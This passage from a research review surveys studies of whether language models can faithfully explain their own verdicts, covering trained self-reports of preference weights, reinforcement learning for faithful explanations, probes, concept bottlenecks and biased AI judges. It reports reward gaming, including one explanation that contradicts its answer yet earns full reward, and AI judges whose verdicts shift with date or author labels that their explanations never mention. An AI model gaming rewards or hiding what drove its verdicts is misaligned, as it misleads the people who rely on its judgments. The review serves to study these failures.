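In the other kind of experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a general tendency, such as taking risks, and then asked the models to describe themselves. The models could report the new tendency fairly accurately, although no example had described it, according to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). But "risk-seeking" is a single label, and explaining a holistic judgment requires reporting how much each of several features counted.

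### One hundred imaginary customers

Plunkett and colleagues therefore instilled numerical weights. They made up 100 customers, each shopping for a different thing. For example, Macbeth was choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and each customer had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They scored each option by putting its attributes on a common scale, multiplying each one by its weight, and adding up the results.

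The customer always chooses the option with the higher score. In a made-up example with two attributes, Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and size a weight of −60. One condo scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for size, which gives 72 − 48 = 24. Another scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 40 − 6 = 34. The second condo is darker, but Macbeth chooses it because it is smaller.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each customer, 5,000 in all. The examples included the options and the choice, but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each customer, answering only "A" or "B" without written reasoning.

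A regression on the new choices produced the fitted weights. These correlated with the instilled weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked well but not perfectly. A faithful report should match the fitted weights, because they describe how the model actually chose. The instilled weights are still useful because they show that a weighted sum is the right kind of formula to fit.

To get the reported weights, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They did this ten times per customer, each time in a new session, and averaged the answers. The model therefore couldn't infer the weights from its own choices.

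| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the untrained models' reports with the trained models' fitted weights, and shows that common sense was almost useless for guessing those weights. The trained models' reports did much better, with a correlation of 0.54, but they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Some of the shortfall may come from error in the fitted weights themselves, since 50 choices are not many for estimating five weights.

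For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the customers and tested them on the other half. They compare the results with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose because those people were reporting their own preferences and had not been trained to do so.

The same training also helped the models report more accurately on preferences that nobody had instilled. The models chose for 100 new customers, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using whatever they already assumed about each customer. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

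This result matters most for explaining ordinary verdicts, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A model that chooses by common sense can also report its weights by common sense, so random weights no longer guard against correct guesses. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. For example, a model that strongly preferred less noise might report a weight of 80, because noise mattered a lot, when the right answer was −80. Correcting that error would raise the correlation without teaching the model anything new about how it chooses.

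### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and much better models have since replaced them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with two newer families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

Atkinson and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. All five learned the choices about equally well, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and instilled weights, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the weights. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative correlations with their fitted weights, and they can't fully explain why.

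The researchers then tuned the training of the largest model and tested it along the way. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the instilled ones, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the fitted weights. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Although the model was trained only on choices, it also learned to report its weights, but long after it had learned to use them.

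The delay may not be typical. In the Gemma models, accurate reports appeared only in some versions of the 31-billion-parameter model, where they developed along with the choices. But in both families, models that chose almost exactly as intended could still report poorly on how they chose, much like the first of Hoffman's two judges.

In one run, the researchers also let the large Qwen model reason in writing before it answered. Its reports were then fairly accurate throughout training, including the period when its immediate reports were poor. A model whose immediate report is inaccurate may therefore still be able to get the right answer another way.

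### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Most users want an explanation in words, not five numbers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds words that influenced a model's verdicts, writes explanations based on those words and trains the model on them. But a word that influences one model may not influence another, so every model needs its own examples.

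Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and the training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Their method has these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or phrase into the question and ask again. The factor mattered if the answer changes.
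3. Have the model write 16 explanations of its second answer.
4. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions a factor that mattered or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust the model so that explanations with an above-average reward for that question become more likely, and the rest less likely.

In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If "secretly" is inserted, the answer might change to Jordan wanting to take credit, and an explanation would then have to mention the secrecy to earn the reward. Some insertions were single words like this one, and others were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

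The table shows results for two models with 8 billion parameters. Each score is the correlation between whether a factor mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it, a measure that Siegel and colleagues introduced earlier.

| | Before training | After training | After training, on unfamiliar sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Inserted words, Qwen3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
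| Hints, Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Hints, Qwen3 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The training clearly worked on new questions of the same kind as those used in training. On unfamiliar question sets, it worked well only for Qwen3 with hints. Scores for inserted words on those sets were close to zero, so the models had probably learned which words tend to matter in certain kinds of question, rather than how to notice what had influenced them.

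Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. The largest gain was for Llama, which went from 0.05 to 0.18 on inserted words after training on hints. (The text of the paper describes this result the other way round from its table.)

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this on familiar kinds of question but still left the insertion out of their explanations, which suggests that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

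### How a model could game the reward

The simplest way for a model to game the reward would be to mention every insertion, or none. Cheah and colleagues prevented this by making half the insertions in the training data matter, so either habit would earn the reward only half the time. They also checked whether the models were copying out large parts of the question to be sure of including the right word, and found no sign of this. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, but it may leave out other things a reader would want to know.

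A bigger weakness is that the reward depends only on whether the explanation contains the inserted word. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one of the options. This changed the model's answer to "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". A trained model then explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't mention that the word influenced it, but it earned the full reward.

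The labels can also go out of date, because training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered, and they did not update these records. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from changed answers, but they didn't measure how much the answers changed.

The researchers propose checking each insertion again during training, but a model could then earn the reward every time by learning to ignore all insertions and mention none of them, unless the researchers kept finding insertions that did matter. Ignoring a teacher's wrong hint is an improvement, but a model that learned to ignore an inserted sentence saying that someone had broken a promise would be a worse judge, even though it would be easier to explain.

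*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's description of itself and its behaviour to agree, and lets the developer choose which of the two to change. In one test, a model described how it handled certain kinds of request, such as those involving discrimination, and a second model used the description to predict when the first would refuse. Training the descriptions raised the accuracy of these predictions from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. Both kinds of training make a model more consistent, but only training the descriptions helps us understand how the original model makes judgments.

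Pres and colleagues also trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own known chance of landing heads, and told it the chances for only half of them. They then rewarded the model for stating chances that fitted its own flips of 40 of the remaining coins. For the ten coins left out of this training, the chances it stated predicted its own flips with an R² of 0.64. A model that had learned the true chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

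### Explanations that follow the current verdicts

Old labels may be less of a problem than they seem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say how an answer would change if one part of the input were removed, using correct answers collected before training. The models' behaviour then changed slightly. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models usually described the new behaviour, even though all their training examples described the old.

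In one of their tests, a model read a story from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and judged whether the main character was in the wrong. An instruction presented the story as either the user's own or somebody else's. Models tend to judge the user more leniently, so the question was whether the verdict would change without that instruction. When the old and new behaviour differed, the explanation matched the new behaviour 82% of the time.

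This happened only when Guo and colleagues also trained the model to keep its verdicts close to the original ones. Otherwise, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. With multiple-choice questions, the explanations followed the model's own behaviour only if at least about 70% of the training labels were right about its current answers. The results are therefore somewhat reassuring only for labels that are slightly outdated.

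### Is this introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know how their models produced accurate reports. The models may have examined how they were choosing, or training on the choices may have given them, as a side effect, a tendency to describe those choices correctly.

The second possibility is easy to imagine because the preferences belonged to characters. Someone who watches Macbeth repeatedly turn down bright condos will learn that he dislikes natural light. The model may have learned the same fact from its training examples, and could use it both when choosing for him and when reporting the weights.

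In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on something that isn't available from the input alone. Second, the report must come from a representation *of* the model's own states, not just from the ordinary processing that produces its answers. Most of the paper is about reports on activations, the numbers inside a network, but it also discusses the experiments on behaviour.

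They accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but point out that it fails the second condition, because a model that works out its answer and reads off the second letter is only doing its ordinary task with an extra step. They call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The study handles the first condition well, though anyone who can collect a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as Plunkett and colleagues did. It does not establish that the second condition is met, because the model may be recalling a stored fact about its preferences.

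Other researchers read the same evidence more favourably. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Betley's models must have used privileged access to describe their tendencies. It also cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by training only a list of numbers that they added to its activations. The model still described itself as risk-seeking. This could be introspection, but the added numbers might instead have made both risky choices and words about risk more likely. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models without special training, but finds that the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

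The most promising behavioural evidence comes from changing a model and seeing whether its reports change too. Guo and colleagues did this, as did Binder and colleagues, who retrained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where the retraining had changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. Such results count against the idea that a model recites a fixed description of itself, but the retraining may have updated the description along with the behaviour.

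In the Qwen model, accurate reports appeared later than the preferences they described, which suggests that learning a preference does not automatically bring a correct description with it. But the model may just have needed more examples to learn the description than to learn the choices.

Singh and colleagues add that training can install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. Such a mechanism may be enough for a developer who wants accurate reports. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to install one in *Introspection Adapters*. They give many copies of a model different known habits, such as downplaying medical problems, then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own habit.

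How a model produces its reports matters most when nobody can check them against its choices, for example because the relevant cases are rare. If the model learned to describe its choices separately from learning to make them, the description could then be wrong without anyone noticing. A report that drew on the process behind the choice would be more likely to stay accurate.

### Preferences without interactions

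All the customers in these experiments choose by adding up five separate contributions, so extra ceiling height is worth the same to Macbeth in a bright condo as in a dark one. The features in the missed meeting interact, because the promise counts for much less in an emergency.

If researchers trained a model on verdicts like those and asked it for one weight per feature, its report could match the fitted weights perfectly and still leave out the interaction. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether their results extend beyond simple preferences of this kind.

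The same gap affects the test with native preferences. Nobody chose those weights, so a weighted sum may not have been the right formula. If GPT-4o's Jean Valjean cared about the price of cereal only when the box was large, the fitted weights would not have shown this, and neither would a report that matched them.

The questions also named the five attributes that mattered, so an accurate report wouldn't reveal an unlisted influence, such as a habit of picking option A. The study by Morris and colleagues had the same limitation.

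The method could be extended to interactions between attributes. Researchers could also give each pair of attributes a random weight, train a model on the resulting choices, and ask it how much one attribute counts when another is high and when it is low. Five attributes form ten pairs, so a full report would contain 15 numbers instead of five. Including larger groups would bring the total to 31.

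We could also ask the kind of question that Guo and colleagues used. After a model gives the missed meeting a 1, we could ask what the score would have been without the emergency, without the promise, and without either. If it correctly answered 6, 0 and 0, we could calculate the interaction of −5 ourselves. But the model could get those answers by judging each new case in turn, so they would show how the score depends on the features but not that the model knew this when it gave the 1.

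## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers about the missed meeting whether it knew how the emergency affected its verdict or just judged each new case when asked. With an open model, they can read the numbers the network computes as it reaches its verdict, and change those numbers to see whether the verdict changes.

### Concepts as directions

A network's activations at each layer are a list of numbers. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a real list, which has thousands, is likewise a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that networks represent a concept as a direction in this space, so that the further a case lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

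Suppose the direction for "broken promise" is (0.8, 0.6) and the activations for a case are (3, 1). To find how far the case lies in that direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3

We erase the concept by subtracting 3 times the direction, which leaves (0.6, −0.8). This point scores 0 for the concept. Adding some of the direction instead strengthens the concept, and researchers call this steering.

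Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used directions to test image classifiers. In their method, TCAV, a user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with some random pictures. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the activations of the two groups, and the concept's direction is at right angles to that boundary. TCAV then calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises when the activations move a tiny step in the direction of stripes:

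sensitivity = (slope of the zebra score) · (direction for stripes)

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect. If moving towards "broken promise" makes a model's verdict harsher in every missed-meeting case, the score is 1, whether the broken promise adds 6 points or 1. A direction also reflects whatever its example pictures have in common. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes.

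More recent work still uses directions but usually makes larger changes. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding the direction for a broad type of moral concern to a language model's activations to test whether the output shifts as expected.

### Forcing a verdict through named concepts

Another approach builds the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of named concepts, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such models to grade knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. If a radiologist thinks the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

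The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. On X-rays, these models did about as well as an ordinary network. On birds, the best one misidentified the species in 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

A bottleneck turns a holistic judgment into one with steps. If a model had to score missed meetings using only two values, "promise" and "emergency", anyone could check those values. But this would be a different model, and its steps wouldn't explain the original model's verdicts.

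Even the new judge's steps may be misleading. Bottleneck models often pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept rather than a yes or no. Suppose ours gives "promise" a 0.91 when the person is young and a 0.96 when they are old. A reader would take both to mean there was a promise, but the second half of the model could use the difference to judge old people more harshly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that this problem, called leakage, can happen even when the model predicts the concepts accurately.

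The problem has been known since at least 2021, when *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. Correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can make its answers worse, because the correction removes the extra information those concepts carried.

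*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses some models that round each concept to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the information carried by the decimals, but it can't supply a concept missing from the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes other designs that let information about the input bypass the bottleneck. This can help accuracy, but the named concepts are then only part of the explanation.

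A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which scored 0.002 while the others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. That design scored low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't explain the answer.

### What a probe can show

In an ordinary network, researchers look for a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If the probe can predict whether a case involves a promise, the activations contain that information, but the network's verdict may not depend on it.

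*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the middle layers of models that count the objects in a picture, the objects' activations affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but these no longer affected the answer.

A network may also contain information that it can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a model which one. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random.

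Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Only 12 of the 100 directions that best matched the probe were among the 100 to which the model's answers were most sensitive.

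Tiwari and colleagues then removed some of these directions while the model was answering "True" or "False". Removing directions that appeared on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random directions changed 1%.

The comparison with random directions matters because any interference with a network may have some effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one kind of moral concern did the most damage to text about that concern. But the test did not include random directions for comparison, so the paper presents the result as preliminary.

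### Do models judge morality separately?

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate machinery for moral verdicts. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227.

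In each of 14 open models, the researchers looked for attention heads that affected moral verdicts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To test a head, they copied its output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the verdict changed. They then selected ten heads per model.

These heads were just as important for other verdicts on conduct. When the prompt contained the word "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Without that word, their share was about 10% smaller for the moral pairs. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

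The models could nevertheless tell the categories apart. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured people's choice of category 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11%. The true effect may be larger, because the edit covered only one layer and other layers could hold the same information.

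A model can therefore correctly classify an act as a moral matter even if that classification hardly affected how strongly it condemned the act. Liga and colleagues also found that many apparently moral features of their sparse autoencoders mostly detected the word "morally" at the end of the prompt.

*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) found directions for judging an act by rules or by its consequences. Steering with them shifted answers about as much as rewording the question did. The directions affect the verdict, but they may represent how the question is phrased rather than a way of reasoning about it.

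### Ethical theories in written reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had language models reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, based on how much the step drew on each. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time.

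The researchers trained probes on two open models to predict these points from the activations at the end of each step. The best probes had errors 17% to 22% lower than a baseline that used only the step number.

This correlation doesn't show that an ethical theory influenced the verdict. The points describe the text of a step, and the probe reads the activations just after the model has written that text, so the probe could succeed only because the activations encode that text.

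Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they stuck to one theory. Steering increased this difference from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5 72B but removed it in Llama 3.3 70B. Only the steered models ran with compressed weights, so compression could account for some of the change.

The paper's highest correlation, 0.961, is between its own measure of consistency and a language model's ratings of how coherent the reasoning was. Huang and colleagues warn that this doesn't independently validate the measure. The language model received labels showing which theory each step used, and its instructions were to give high marks for sticking to one theory, which the measure also scores highly. Three people who rated the reasoning without those labels gave all three groups, from consistent to inconsistent, an average of about 81 out of 100.

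### Checking the concepts that an explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare a model's own explanation with what happens inside it. Their method has three steps:

1. Another language model lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important.
2. The researchers test whether each concept is present or has an effect inside the model while it answers.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of the listed concepts that pass.

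They applied this to two tasks. In the first, models completed two-part facts, such as the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. If the explanation named Ingmar Bergman, the researchers looked for him in the activations, using a technique that translates activations into words. In the second, models sorted news articles and legal texts by topic, and the researchers erased the direction for each concept the explanation named to see whether the probability of the chosen topic changed.

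The table shows average faithfulness when the model's answer was correct.

| | Two-part facts | News | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 87% | 95% |

Larger Gemma models did better on the facts task, but not consistently on the other texts. Bhan and colleagues also found a direction that distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations. Steering with this direction on the facts task made 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

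The facts task is a poor model for holistic judgments because it has a natural intermediate step, identifying the director. It also tests only whether the director's name can be read from the model's activations, not whether the answer depended on it. Even when models answered correctly, the technique found the right name only 48% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the models may have gone directly from the film to the country, or the technique may have missed the name.

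Erasing concepts is a better test, but the score still doesn't count omissions. If a model gave a 1 to a promise broken in an emergency and explained it with "because she had promised", the model could score 100% without mentioning the emergency. The test would also miss any important influence that isn't on the researchers' list of concepts or that a probe can't detect.

### Training models to describe their own computations

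Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of such tools to train models. They asked about three properties of a network:

- what kinds of text activate a particular feature
- whether and how the answer would change if some activations came from a different text
- whether and how the answer would change if part of the input were missing

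To test whether a model explains itself better than another model can, the researchers trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer the last two kinds of question about Qwen. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right.

| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Replaced activations | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

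Qwen explained itself better than Llama did, but only after training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing what activates its own features. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 64 and 74 when describing the same features, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller model's activations.

Two close relatives of the 8B model, Llama 3 8B and a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77. A model can therefore explain a different model if their activations are similar. This makes sense because the researchers inserted the activations into the explainer's input, and a similar network is already suited to interpreting them.

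Similarity also reduced the number of training examples needed. With 0.8% of the training data, the 8B Llama reached 71% of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen reached 35%.

These experiments used facts and multiple-choice questions rather than moral or aesthetic judgments. The missing part of the input was always a hint, such as "Hint: A". Questions of this kind could also be asked about a holistic judgment, as in the test by Guo and colleagues with stories from a web forum.

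### Accurate reports that bypass the signal

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives an example of a report that is true but not based on introspection. A model can correctly say that it is a transformer because it was trained to, without examining its own structure.

Tang, Kim and colleagues tested for this problem in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They trained small models to read a text and then report a signal from inside themselves, such as a particular neuron's activity at one word. The text affects that activity, so a model could learn to guess the value from the text without reading the neuron. They call this causal bypass.

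To test whether the model was reading the neuron's value or guessing it from the text, the researchers changed the value while the model was running. The model should report the new value if it was reading the neuron, and something close to the old value if it was guessing.

After ordinary training, the models' reports matched natural values well but often failed this test. The reports were most accurate for early layers and for words near the end of the text, where their correlation with the new values reached 0.86. For late layers and earlier words, they were no better than chance.

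The researchers then trained the models to report replaced values too. This removed most of the bypass without making reports of natural values less accurate. It helped more on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the models did not learn to report neurons or layers that were absent from training.

A neuron's activity is much simpler than a reason for a verdict, and Tang and colleagues accept that their models may do little more than a probe does. They also say the test may be too strict when a concept is spread over many neurons or when the network can compensate for a change to one neuron.

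Researchers could try the same kind of test on the missed meeting by erasing "emergency" from the activations but leaving the text alone. If the score then rose from 1 to 6 but the model still cited the emergency to explain it, the model would be basing its explanation on the text rather than on what had produced the new score.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a link between choices and reports in models that had learned imaginary customers' preferences. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose as intended, but only one accurately reported the weights behind its choices. For each model, the researchers calculated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

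Reporting relied most on layer 38 in all the models. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others. Those models may have stored the preference too late in the network for the reporting process to use it. A result from a smaller model supports this explanation, as it reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

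The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so we can't determine from a single model's score whether its report is accurate. An accurate model with a low score might have learned the right description separately from the preference.

### When no word fits

All these methods require someone to name the concept, but the direction that affects a verdict may not match any human word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines have some concepts that people lack, and that even a shared word such as "sentiment" may mean different things to machines and people.

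Liga and colleagues found a likely example. In all 14 models, a single direction shifted verdicts on morality, manners, prudence, taste and evidence, as well as on how good a thing or situation was. "Morally wrong" would be too narrow a name for the direction, and "bad" would be closer but not very informative.

Aesthetic preferences could be even harder to put into words if Sibley was right that grace depends on an exact combination of lines and colours. Suppose a model prefers one drawing to another because of a direction that only partly matches "delicate". Anyone could understand the explanation "because it is more delicate", but it would leave something out. We could describe the direction accurately by listing its several thousand numbers, but the list would be unreadable.

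We can estimate how much the word "delicate" leaves out. The cosine between two directions measures how well they match, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is 0.7 and activations vary equally in all directions, "delicate" accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in what the model is responding to. An explanation could give that figure along with the word.

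Features from a sparse autoencoder don't solve this problem, because people or language models still have to label them and the autoencoder doesn't capture everything. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, it failed to reproduce about a fifth of the activations, by a standard measure of error.

Another option is to teach people and models new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers taught a model an invented word for one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for a synonym, it suggested "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions did make the answers much shorter, so the synonym was accurate in that sense, but nobody could have understood it without running the experiment.

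People could also learn a concept from examples, which is how TCAV defines one. Researchers could show someone the drawings that lie furthest in each direction and let them look for the difference, much as Isenberg's critic directs attention to an outline. Asking the person to place new drawings would then test whether they had understood.

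## Studies of AI judges and human raters

Language models now grade student essays, screen job applications and rank other models' answers. People do this work too, and developers train AI assistants on their ratings. Most people who rely on an AI judge can see only its verdicts and explanations, not its internal workings. A judge often gives a short reason with its verdict, and a student who reads "the argument lacks structure" will naturally assume this is why the mark was low.

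### Labels that change the verdict

Researchers can test such reasons by attaching a made-up label to a text, then checking whether the label changes the verdict and whether the judge mentions it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a sentence giving its supposed author (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or its supposed date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

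GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, but 42% when the dates were swapped. For stories, the figures were 77% and 61%. Gemini chose the first of two stories 83% of the time when that story was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations, which were about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

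The difference of 30 percentage points means that GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the later date on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs. The date decided the verdict in those pairs, but none of the explanations mentioned it. In other pairs the date may have made no difference, and the explanations were then right to omit it. We therefore learn little from how often a judge mentions a label unless we also know how often the label changed the verdict.

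The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the models were explaining verdicts they had already given. This makes the study a better guide to holistic judgments than tests in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

Whether the date *should* have mattered is a separate question. If a judge rejected a 1950 answer about the structure of DNA because it was out of date, and said so, the explanation would be both faithful and sensible.

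*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some results for dates. "Shift" is the change in percentage points when the labels were swapped, and "mention" is the share of explanations that mentioned the date.

| | Factual answers: shift, mention | Stories: shift, mention |
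|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30, 0% | 16, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13, 0% | 9, 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37, 46% | 31, 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32, 57% | 29, 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37, 0% | 14, 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. The largest shift was 74 points, for Qwen's preference for stories by "educated" authors, and Qwen mentioned education in 13% of those explanations. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, while the judges mentioned the label in an average of 2% of explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers.

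So the explanations were least informative for creative writing, which is also where judgments are most holistic. This may be because a recent date seems a sensible reason to trust a factual answer but an odd one to prefer a story. Models' explanations, like people's, may include an influence mainly when it sounds like a good reason.

The ethnicity labels show the opposite mismatch. On factual answers, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the labels produced shifts of only −3 and 0 points. The explanations may still have been true, since a model may have mentioned ethnicity only to dismiss it, or opposite changes may have cancelled out.

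Labels also affect newer judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked the 20 most useful items from a list of 200 story ingredients, such as an event or a character. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The selections contained no prose written by the models, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made them.

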